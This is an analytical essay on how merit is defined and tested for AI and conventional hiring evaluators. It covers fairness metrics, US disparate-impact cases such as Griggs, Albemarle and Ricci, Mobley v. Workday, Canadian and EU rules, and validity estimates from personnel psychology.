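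People also differ from each other in this way. When Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to a rater's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When they used the average of the other three raters' scores instead, the result contradicted the rater's choice in 28.8% of cases. Some raters may have adjusted their criterion scores to fit the answer they already preferred, which would make the first figure too low. But given the second figure, a panel could agree on a rule, apply it perfectly to its average scores, and still often get a result that a given member would reject.

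Raters also appeared to weight the criteria differently. In seven of the 23 conflicting pairs, raters chose opposite overall winners, and in four of those seven, the raters who disagreed had given identical criterion scores. Some of this may be carelessness, but people who value the same qualities differently would also disagree in this way.

An organisation that has to choose can declare an extra rule. For HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues tried a rule that gives each of the four criteria a weight between 20% and 40%. It settled 756 more comparisons than dominance did, but 3.9% of these verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice, against 0.9% for dominance. A variant that let safety weigh up to 55% left 238 of the 756 undecided, those where safety alone opposed the other three criteria. An organisation can therefore stop the other criteria from automatically outvoting safety without setting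 an exact weight for it.

It could also infer the limits from sample choices, and researchers have tried to learn a whole community's trade-off rule from its ratings. When Pan and colleagues used up to four choices per rater, two of the 80 raters had made choices that no set of weights could fit.

None of these tests involved job applicants, and the researchers chose the mix of conflicts, so the rates do not show how often hiring tools invent a trade-off. Controlled experiments that measure the implicit weights of hiring models address that question more directly.

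### Merit that depends on who else is chosen

So far we have assumed that each candidate can be scored separately, but this can fail when an employer hires several people. Suppose P can do tasks a, b and c, Q can do a and b, and R can do only d. If candidates get one point for each task they can do, P scores 3, Q scores 2 and R scores 1, so an evaluator asked for the best two would pick P and Q. But P and Q cover only three tasks between them, while P and R cover all four, so R belongs in the best pair despite having the lowest score. If P learned to do d, R would add nothing to the pair, even though R's own abilities hadn't changed.

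*On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues, 2022) allows for this by defining a person's merit as their expected marginal contribution. This is how much adding them would raise a group's value, averaged over every group the employer might choose and weighted by each group's probability. In symbols, if π(S) is the probability that the employer chooses group S and U(S) is the value of that group, person i's expected marginal contribution is the sum over all groups of π(S) × [U(S with i) − U(S)]. If the employer is certain to choose P alone, R's expected marginal contribution is 1 and Q's is 0.

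An older measure, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, does not depend on whom the employer is likely to choose. If P, Q and R join the firm one at a time in a random order, each person's Shapley value is the average number of tasks they can do that nobody before them could. Over the six possible orders, P averages 2 and Q and R average 1 each, because P and Q share the credit for a and b. So Q ranks above R on individual scores, level with R on the Shapley value, and below R once P has the job. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the Shapley value corresponds to expected marginal contribution when the employer favours nobody.

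They object that the Shapley value gives credit for groups that no sensible employer would choose. In their example, an engineering team needs two people. Alice and Bob together are worth 2, Alice and Carlos are worth 1, Carlos and David are worth 1, and every other group is worth nothing. Bob and Carlos have the same Shapley value. But some of Carlos's credit comes from working with David, and an employer would always do at least as well with Alice as with David. If the employer never picks David without Alice and treats all the remaining groups as equally likely, Bob's expected marginal contribution is 1/12 and Carlos's is −1/12, so the change in the employer's policy moves Bob ahead.

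Kleine Buening and colleagues call a selection policy meritocratic if its expected value would not rise from replacing a candidate it is more likely to select with one it is less likely to select, or from always including a particular person. This standard is fairly weak. For example, hiring Carlos and David meets it, although the pair is worth half as much as Alice and Bob, because no single replacement or addition improves the team. Neither Alice nor Bob has a valid complaint alone, but they would have a good one together.

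The researchers also simulated a year's admissions to a Norwegian master's programme, with 200 artificial applicants modelled on real application and exam records. The simulated faculty wanted strong results spread across three courses. A method that could accept or reject each applicant individually came close to meeting the definition of meritocracy. A single formula based on school grades produced much less value, and many swaps of an admitted applicant for a rejected one would have improved its choices. An evaluator that scores each résumé separately has the same limitation as the formula.

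There is still a good case for the formula, because applicants can know it in advance and it treats similar people similarly, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider especially suitable for college admissions. R can train for a job that requires task d but cannot train to fit whoever else applies. By Wisniewska's reasoning about career planning, this counts against making merit depend on the group, even where doing so would produce a better team.

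### The objective inside fairness tests

The simulation also tested a fairness requirement that the faculty admit men and women at rates within ten percentage points of each other. With this requirement, the expected value fell and the choices moved further from meritocracy, which Kleine Buening and colleagues interpret as a tension between merit and equality between groups. But because they had defined merit by the faculty's aim, any constraint that made the faculty depart from its best choice would have looked like a loss of merit.

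Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that common definitions of algorithmic fairness make the same assumption. One of these definitions, predictive parity, requires the people an employer hires from each group to have the same average merit, where merit is whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's contribution to profit. If an employer could predict perfectly who would earn the firm more than their wage, and hired exactly those people, everyone hired from either group would be profitable. The employer would then pass the test automatically, however few people it hired from one group.

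Better prediction can therefore improve fairness in this sense while making people less equal. Suppose that 60% of one group and 80% of another would be profitable, and that an employer who cannot tell individuals apart hires everyone. The share of hired workers who are profitable differs between the groups, so the employer fails predictive parity. With perfect prediction, the employer hires only the profitable workers and satisfies predictive parity, but 40% of the first group and 20% of the second lose their jobs.

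Kasy and Abebe found a similar pattern in records from COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts. They compared a scenario in which scores were adjusted in black defendants' favour with one in which scores predicted reoffending perfectly. Among defendants with medium or high scores, the gap between black and white reoffending rates fell from 12 percentage points in the first scenario to zero in the second, but the estimated gap in average jail time rose from 12 days to 23. The jail estimates rely on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded characteristics received different scores only by chance.

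In an example from Kasy (2024), *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, a firm's algorithm passes over Lakisha for promotion because it predicts that she is more likely than her colleagues to have children, and Jamal because he is more likely to have to care for elderly relatives. If working outside regular hours increases profits, an economist who defines bias as a departure from profit maximisation would find no bias here. Kasy and Abebe therefore ask who gets to choose the objective. They propose inferring from an algorithm's decisions how much weight it would have to place on each person's welfare for those decisions to be optimal, and treating these weights as a measure of social power.

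Kasy and Abebe's argument does not apply to every fairness test. They exempt disparate impact because it does not refer to merit. In the invented example, the perfect predictor hires 60% of one group and 80% of the other, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the 80% rule even though it passes predictive parity. The employer could still defend itself by showing that its selection is job-related, which would make its objective relevant again.

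The result also depends on nearly perfect prediction. When prediction is imperfect and the groups differ, several fairness definitions conflict with each other, and meeting them can cost the employer money. Kasy replies that these conflicts fade as errors approach zero, because error rates that are all close to zero are also close to each other. That is true, but predictions in real hiring are far from perfect, so the fairness definitions can still constrain an employer.

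A better reply is that the formulas don't require merit to mean profit. Kasy cites a 2019 study of a healthcare algorithm that gave black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it used costs as a stand-in for health. An auditor who accepted cost as the right measure could have missed the problem that an auditor using health would have found. Kasy and Abebe's argument is therefore a reason to choose the measure of merit carefully and to let someone other than the employer question it, but not to abandon the tests.

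Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people", and that an assessment of harm therefore has to examine the organisation that uses the algorithm.

Kasy would judge algorithms by how they affect people's welfare, usually giving more weight to those who are worse off. This brings Lakisha's interests into the calculation, but somebody still has to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it, and how much extra weight the worse-off should get. Kasy also allows for a hybrid that gives the employer's profits some weight. The same calculation could favor promoting Lakisha or passing her over again, depending on the size of that weight.

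## What courts and regulators have accepted as job-related

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read it to cover disparate impact too, so an employer may have to show in court that a hiring standard is job-related. To do that, the employer must compare the standard with good performance in the job, so someone has to define good performance. In the leading cases, the employer nearly always defined it.

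### Measuring the person for the job

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), thirteen black workers at a North Carolina power station challenged a diploma requirement and two tests. Until 1965 the company had employed black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. When it ended that policy, it began requiring a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. It soon let existing staff without a diploma transfer if they passed the Wonderlic, a short test of general intelligence, and the Bennett, a test of mechanical comprehension.

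The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

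The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway, because Duke Power had never seriously studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the work. A vice president testified that the company expected the requirements to improve the general quality of its workforce. But white employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do the jobs satisfactorily and earn promotions. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

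Burger looked at Duke Power's own promotions and its view of who was performing satisfactorily, and pointed out that people without diplomas did well on both measures. He did not tell the company what makes a good coal handler.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court considered a paper mill's attempt to supply the kind of study that Duke Power lacked. The mill required applicants for its skilled jobs to pass the Wonderlic and the Beta, a test of non-verbal intelligence. Four months before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to run. The officials tested 105 employees, only four of them black, in ten groups of jobs. Two supervisors then ranked the employees in each group without seeing their scores.

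The chart that FindLaw reproduces with the opinion shows some high correlations, such as 0.81 between one form of the Wonderlic and the rankings of 21 paper-mill hands. But among eight stock-room workers, neither form correlated with the rankings at all, and the Beta's correlation was −0.50. Both tests correlated significantly with the rankings in only two of the ten groups.

The Supreme Court rejected the study because the psychologist had not analysed what skills the jobs needed, most of the jobs studied were senior although the tests screened people for entry-level ones, and nearly everyone in the study was white and experienced. Its objection to the supervisors' rankings matters most for AI evaluators. Officials had asked supervisors which employees "did a better job", even when the employees were doing different jobs. The Court said there was no way to know what criteria the supervisors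 had used, or whether any two of them had used the same ones. A correlation of 0.81 between test scores and these rankings therefore could not justify a test that excluded most black applicants.

The same objection could defeat many modern evaluators. A model trained on recruiters' past choices predicts what recruiters preferred. If nobody recorded the reasons for those choices, a court following *Albemarle* has nothing to compare with the job. An AI judge told to find the "better match" has much the same problem as the mill's supervisors.

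*Albemarle* still left employers free to decide what counted as good work, but they had to define it. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but feared that if courts enforced the EEOC's testing guidelines too rigidly, employers who couldn't afford an "impossibly expensive and complex validation study" would turn to quotas. The same worry is central to the Justice Department's case in 2026.

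In *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Court was much easier to satisfy. Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a test of verbal ability, and black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that a disparate impact alone does not violate the Constitution, which is why Title VII matters so much in this field. It also accepted the test as job-related under the civil-service rules because the government had shown that scores on it predicted scores in the police training course, and it did not require proof that they also predicted how well people policed.

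Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that a written test may predict performance on other written tests and little else. His objection is a good one, though police recruits do need to be able to learn the law they will enforce. The force chose training results as its performance measure and so defined a good candidate as one who learns well in a classroom, whereas the police departments in Sturm and Guinier's essay wanted strength and speed.

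### Hunches, burdens and the 1991 Act

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that disparate-impact law covers subjective judgment as well as tests. Clara Watson, a black bank employee, applied for four supervisory posts and each time lost to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgment. The Court reasoned that if subjective judgment were exempt, any employer could protect a bad test by adding an interview. Duke Power, for example, might have avoided its defeat by making its test one factor in a supervisor's overall impression. Under *Watson*, an employer today cannot escape the law merely by having a recruiter look at an AI evaluator's scores before deciding.

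But the justices disagreed about how an employer could justify such judgments. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of them, thought that standardised tests could not accurately measure qualities such as common sense, loyalty and tact, and that courts should not expect formal validation of every hiring practice. Blackmun replied that employers could validate subjective assessments too, and that the difficulty of doing so was no reason to excuse them. O'Connor's position gives an employer's idea of merit the most protection when the employer has written little of it down.

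*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made such cases harder to win. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most people in the better jobs were white and most people on the cannery line were not. The Court ruled that this gap was not enough and that the workers had to identify the particular practice that caused it. It also ruled that an employer only had to produce evidence of a business reason, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

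Congress reversed the second ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is otherwise hostile to the doctrine, a case that gets as far as trial now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
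2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The Act does not define "job related" or "business necessity". It allows applicants to challenge a whole decision process as one practice if they can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis, which could help people judged by a model that merges hundreds of signals into one score. It also prohibits employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex, so a vendor cannot correct a biased evaluator by adding five points to every woman's score.

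### The Uniform Guidelines

Most of the detail on how to prove job-relatedness comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. They are also the source of the 80% (or four-fifths) rule for spotting adverse impact. The rule only guides enforcement, so a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if there are enough applicants to make chance an unlikely explanation, and a larger gap may not count if only a handful of people applied.

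An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can validate it in three ways. Criterion-related validation uses data to show that scores predict important parts of work behaviour. For the software salesperson in Greenhouse's sample posting, the firm might check whether people with higher scores later sold more. Content validation shows that the procedure is a fair sample of the work, such as a mock sales call. Construct validation shows that the procedure measures a trait, such as persuasiveness, and that this trait is important for doing the job well.

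Each method starts from a description of good work. The employer usually has to supply it through a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in the job do and which parts matter most. But an employer can use production rates, error rates, absence or length of service as the performance measure without a full analysis if it shows why the measure matters in its business. If it uses success in training, it should show that the training is relevant to the job, which is more than the Court required in *Davis*.

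The Guidelines also don't let an employer use content validation to defend a procedure that claims to measure traits such as intelligence, judgment or leadership, because a test doesn't resemble a trait closely enough. An employer whose language model scores résumés for "leadership" would need data showing that the scores predict job performance, or a well-supported construct study, rather than just a plausible rubric. If it ranks people by score rather than only setting a minimum, it also has to show that a higher score means better work.

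### The New Haven firefighters

The New Haven case from section two depended on a trade-off rule. In late 2003, 118 firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had hired a specialist firm, which interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and surveyed them about their tasks. The firm wrote a multiple-choice exam about the job and an oral exam in which candidates described how they would handle particular incidents. Panels of senior officers from outside Connecticut marked the oral exam, and most members of each panel were from minorities.

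To pass, a candidate needed a combined score of 70%.

| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58% | |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 54% |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 34% |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% | |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 38% | 59% |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% | 59% |

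All four minority pass rates fell well short of 80% of the white rate. Passing also didn't guarantee promotion, because the city's charter required it to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. Under that rule, the only candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant posts were ten white firefighters, while seven white and two Hispanic firefighters were eligible for the seven captain posts. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city for discriminating against them.

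In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of its promotion exams. It held that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose a disparate-impact case. New Haven lacked that basis because the exams were job-related and nobody had shown that an equally valid alternative was available.

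One suggested alternative was to change the weights. The written exam counted for 60% of the score and the oral exam for 40%, a ratio set by the city's contract with the firefighters' union rather than by the specialist firm's study of the job. Weighting the written exam at 30% and the oral at 70% would have let the city consider two black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, presumed that the city and the union had a rational reason for weighting the written exam at 60 percent and the oral exam at 40, since nobody had shown that the split was arbitrary. He found no evidence that a 30/70 split would be equally valid, and said that changing the formula once the results were known might violate the ban on altering scores by race. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the city had never asked whether the ratio suited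 the job. Nearby Bridgeport had considered that question and given the oral exam more weight because it came closer to what officers face at a fire.

Ginsburg had the stronger argument about merit. The 60/40 weighting came from a contract with a union that had some claim to speak for the firefighters, but neither fact shows that it picks better lieutenants. Kennedy had a strong point about timing, however. Once everyone knows who wins under each formula, choosing a formula amounts to choosing the winners. He also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. His argument is a reason to settle an AI evaluator's weights before any applications arrive, especially as a recruiter can re-rank 400 people under new weights in seconds.

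Michael Briscoe, a black firefighter, had the highest oral score of the 77 candidates for lieutenant but came 24th overall. He sued separately, arguing that the written exam counted for too much. He said other fire departments typically used weights closer to 30 percent written and 70 percent oral, which would have earned him a promotion. A trial judge dismissed his case because of *Ricci*. In *Briscoe v. City of New Haven* (2011), a federal appeals court revived it, holding that *Ricci* could not bar his claim because he had not taken part in that case.

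The appeals court did not decide whether the 60/40 ratio was right. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court had presumed the ratio reasonable without hearing evidence for it. So two of the best-known rulings on merit in American employment law left in place a ratio set by collective bargaining.

### The federal retreat since 2025

The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", directing the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). Both sides claim to be defending merit. The order presents the doctrine as an obstacle to hiring on merit, while Burger presented it in *Griggs* as a way to make job qualifications "the controlling factor".

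On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional. It argued mainly that because nearly every hiring standard affects some protected group more than another, an employer who can lose a lawsuit over a statistical gap between groups has a reason to hire by race until the gap disappears. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, and in the Office's view it also bars the government from pushing employers to do so. The leading example is New Haven, which discarded a job-related exam because of the race of the people who did well on it.

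The Office would keep disparate-impact claims as a way of exposing practices that probably hide intentional discrimination, but would limit them at each step. Applicants would first have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap. The employer would then only have to show that the practice was a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. If it did, applicants would have to prove that an alternative would serve the employer equally well, including in cost.

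It also attacked the burden the Uniform Guidelines put on employers. By its count, an employer has to document 34 "essential" items for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study. It cited the law professor Gail Heriot, who considers these requirements incomprehensible to the typical employer and a deterrent to innovative hiring. The criticism has some merit, since a firm with thirty staff can hardly run a proper validation study.

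The opinion is weakest on what counts as job-related. It says courts should presume that certain practices are job-related, including aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements. Duke Power lost *Griggs* over those two kinds of requirement, and Congress passed the 1991 Act to put the burden of proof back on employers. A presumption in the employer's favour returns much of that burden to the applicant. The Office replies that the facts of *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since an openly segregated company introduced tests on the day the law took effect. The facts did suggest that risk, but the Court assumed the company had good intent and said that this was no defence.

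If courts adopted this reading, few AI evaluators would fail the second step. A tool that compares a résumé with a job description has a plausible connection to the job almost by definition, even if it compares them badly.

The DOJ opinion does not bind courts. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that it changes neither Title VII nor the right of individuals to sue under it. Claims under state law also survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Applicants could therefore still sue an employer that stopped checking its evaluator, even if the government did not.

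The EEOC has started to dismantle the rules that the opinion criticised. In October 2026 it asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The same month, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the paperwork that employers complain about, but also the most detailed official description of what satisfies "job related". Judges would still have to apply the phrase, using the statute, the old cases and expert witnesses.

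In July the EEOC also voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforces by race and sex, a requirement since 1966. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to stereotype and discriminate to improve their figures, while the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said that ending them would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports don't cover applicants, so they can't show whether a particular evaluator is biased, but the agency has used them to decide where to investigate.

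### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest American test of these rules on AI evaluators is a 2023 lawsuit against the software vendor Workday. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, who is black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software and got none. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday may act as the employers' agent when it does screening they would otherwise do themselves.

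In June 2026 Lin also allowed most of the applicants' newer claims to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that in one of these, the applicants allege that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in work history. An employer might have innocent reasons to prefer unbroken experience, but that preference also excludes people who stopped work because they were ill. Workday replied that its tools look only at job qualifications and never at race, age or disability. That would answer a charge of intentional discrimination, but disparate-impact claims concern practices that are neutral on their face.

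The applicants have asked to sue as a class, and Workday opposed this in November 2026. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions at issue. It says that two different companies built the three challenged features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday also wants to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, arguing that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

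Workday's strongest argument is that one trial can't easily judge thousands of job postings if each employer chose its own settings. The company also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker, because people joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A comparison of selection rates by age would be better evidence, but Workday says that the data the applicants obtained contain no ages and that their expert did not analyse the question.

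The Justice Department's opinion does not help Workday with the age claim, which rests on a separate statute that the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left aside.

After more than three years, the court has not yet considered job-relatedness. The parties are still arguing about who made the decisions and whether the software scored the applicants. If Workday convinces the judge that its customers are responsible, applicants may have to sue employers one at a time, and many employers could say they relied on a vendor's score without knowing how it worked.

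### Canada and the European Union

Canadian law requires more of the employer. Tawney Meiorin had done her job well for three years as a forest firefighter in British Columbia when the province introduced a fitness test. One part required candidates to run 2.5 kilometres in 11 minutes. On her fourth try Meiorin was 49.4 seconds too slow, and she lost her job. About two thirds of men passed on their first attempt, compared with 35% of women.

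In its 1999 *Meiorin* decision, the Supreme Court of Canada required an employer to prove three things about a standard that excludes a protected group. The employer must have adopted the standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job, and in the honest belief that the standard was necessary for that purpose. The standard must also be reasonably necessary, which means that the employer can't accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship. British Columbia's aerobic fitness standard for firefighters met the first two requirements but failed the third, because the province had not shown that firefighters need that level of fitness to work safely. Its researchers had measured people who already did the job and had not checked whether women needed the same aerobic capacity to do it.

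In the United States an applicant has to find a workable alternative, whereas in Canada the employer has to show that none exists. The Canadian test would therefore make an arbitrary cut-off harder to defend, such as an AI score of 70 chosen because it is a round number. But the test's first step concerns the general purpose of the standard, and the judges readily accepted the province's stated purpose of fighting fires safely and efficiently.

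The European Union's AI Act classes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and imposes duties that apply before anyone sues. The provider, usually the vendor, must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records, and design the system for human oversight. The employer must assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and tell applicants about its use. Employers must also inform workers' representatives before using such a system on their own staff. A person who suffers a serious adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role.

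These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the national governments backed that date. The Act's ban on systems that infer workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

One of the Act's documentation rules comes closer to the question of merit than anything in the American cases. It requires the provider to describe what the system is designed to optimise for and how relevant its different parameters are. The provider would thus have to put its target and at least some of its trade-offs in writing, even if no group did worse than another. But the document is for regulators, who check whether the provider followed the required process. The rule does not entitle applicants to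 read the document or oblige the provider to choose a better target.

### The employer's purpose as the yardstick

Suppose the software firm's evaluator passes 50% of men and 35% of women, and the firm has validated its scores against first-year sales. A woman it rejects could argue that the sales figures are unreliable, or that the evaluator predicts them poorly. She can use *Albemarle* to demand that the firm explain what its ratings mean. This is useful because an evaluator can't meet an unstated standard, and many employers have never had to explain their ratings.

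She would have much less success arguing that the firm should care about keeping its customers. First-year sales are a legitimate goal, and the Guidelines may not even require a full job analysis for such an output measure. The third step would not help her either. If she proposed a method that selected more women and kept more customers but produced slightly lower first-year sales, the firm could answer that her method was not equally effective. A court would be judging her alternative by the firm's chosen goal, which is what she disputes.

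The law rules out a few purposes. An employer can't defend a preference for white salespeople by pointing to racist customers, so the shoe-shop owner in Wisniewska's example would lose in court. The Office of Legal Counsel also says that racial diversity can't count as a business necessity, which would exclude something that some employers consider part of a good workforce.

Outside those exclusions, American disparate-impact law does not prohibit a foolish standard that affects every group equally. For example, an evaluator that rejected everyone who used a semicolon could be useless for finding salespeople. But if men and women, and people of every race and age, used semicolons at the same rate, no applicant could use this doctrine to make the firm justify the standard.

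## Validation studies and the choice of what to predict

An employer that rejects everyone who uses a semicolon could test whether the rule works, even if no court requires it to. It would need writing samples from people it has hired and some record of how well each does the job. Work psychologists have run such validation studies for about a century. The studies can show that a selection method fails to predict what the employer cares about, or that another method predicts it better. But someone first has to quantify what the employer cares about.

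### From scores to a validity coefficient

Suppose the software firm gives its salespeople a structured interview, in which everyone gets the same questions and interviewers mark the answers by the same guide. The firm then correlates the marks with managers' ratings of the same people. A correlation of 1 would mean the marks predict the ratings perfectly, and 0 that they don't help at all. Psychologists usually adjust the raw correlation upwards, because two problems tend to make it too low.

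Supervisors' ratings are unreliable. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker typically correlate at only .5 or .6. To estimate how well a test would predict ratings without this error, researchers divide the raw correlation between test and ratings by the square root of the correlation between supervisors. In 59 studies of job-knowledge tests, the average raw correlation was .31, and dividing by the square root of .60 gives .40. If the raw correlation were the same but the supervisors' ratings correlated at .52, the result would be .43, so less reliable ratings make the test look better. The correction also removes only the errors that supervisors don't share. If both mark down women who speak bluntly, it treats their prejudice as part of true performance.

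The other problem is range restriction, which arises because an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces let 1,036 candidates into pilot training regardless of their test scores. Robert Thorndike reported in *Personnel Selection* (1949) that the scores correlated .64 with success in training. Among the 136 candidates who would have met the standard in force later in the war, the correlation was only .18. An analyst who had seen only those 136 might have concluded that the tests were nearly useless. Researchers correct for this by comparing how much scores vary among applicants with how much they vary among the people hired.

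### The correction that overshot

For more than two decades, the standard reference on hiring methods was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They estimated the correlation with job performance at .54 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, and at .51 for both structured interviews and tests of general cognitive ability. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, found that many of these figures were too high because researchers had corrected for range restriction in studies that had little of it.

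The size of the right correction depends on how the employer chose the people in the study. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on the test alone, the scores of those hired have 60% of the spread of all applicants' scores, and the correction can raise the correlation by up to two thirds. If it instead hires the top half by another method that correlates .5 with the test, the spread is 92%, and the correction raises the correlation by less than a tenth.

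In about 80% of validation studies, researchers give a new test to existing staff, whom the employer hired by other means. These studies have no data on applicants, so they can't show how much hiring narrowed the spread of test scores, which is called range restriction. Researchers conducting meta-analyses took the correction for it from the few studies with applicant data, where employers had often used the test to hire, and applied it to all the studies. In one European meta-analysis of ability tests, corrections for rater error and range restriction raised the average correlation from .29 to .62, although 78% of the studies had tested existing staff.

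Some corrections rested on even weaker evidence. A 1993 meta-analysis of job-knowledge tests raised its estimate from .40 to .62 using range-restriction figures that another team had made up to demonstrate the arithmetic. The 1998 estimate for cognitive ability came from older government studies for which Hunter had no applicant data. Hunter substituted the spread of scores among workers in all jobs combined, which implied that staff in a typical job had only 67% of the applicants' spread. In a later set of 264 comparable studies, the figure was 94%.

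Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used these methods and taught them to students. Where they lacked sound information about range restriction, they did not correct for it, because a small underestimate seemed better than a large overestimate. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) lists their figures beside the older ones. The "low end" in the table is the value that validity should exceed in about 90% of settings. The last column shows how far the average white score exceeds the average black score, in standard deviations.

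| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end | Black–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | 0.23 |
| Job-knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | 0.54 |
| Biodata, scored from past outcomes | .35 | .38 | .26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 0.32 |

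The methods with the highest validity estimates sample the work itself or draw on experience relevant to it. Biodata are questions about a person's history. In the kind studied here, developers gave each answer the weight that best predicted performance in earlier data, so it is the traditional method most similar to an AI evaluator trained on outcomes. It predicts performance fairly well, but it needs large samples, and nobody has to explain why an answer counts.

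None of these estimates covers AI evaluators. When Sackett and colleagues published, researchers did not yet have a comparable body of evidence on methods such as automatically scored essays and recorded interviews.

### What a correlation of .42 means

Structured interviews correlate at .42 with performance ratings once rater error is removed, so they account for about 18% of the variance in those ratings (.42 squared). The other 82% reflects things the interview doesn't capture. The 1998 figure of .51 implied that interviews accounted for 26%.

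Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, argue that squaring a validity coefficient misleads people. A test with a validity of .40 is worth twice as much to an employer as one with .20, if they cost the same, but squaring makes it look four times as good. They are right about comparisons between tests. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of .42 means that the candidate with the higher score performs better in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. An employer that hired the top tenth of a large pool would get people who perform, on average, about three quarters of a standard deviation better than the typical applicant. So a test with a modest correlation can be very valuable to a large employer even though its scores misjudge many individuals.

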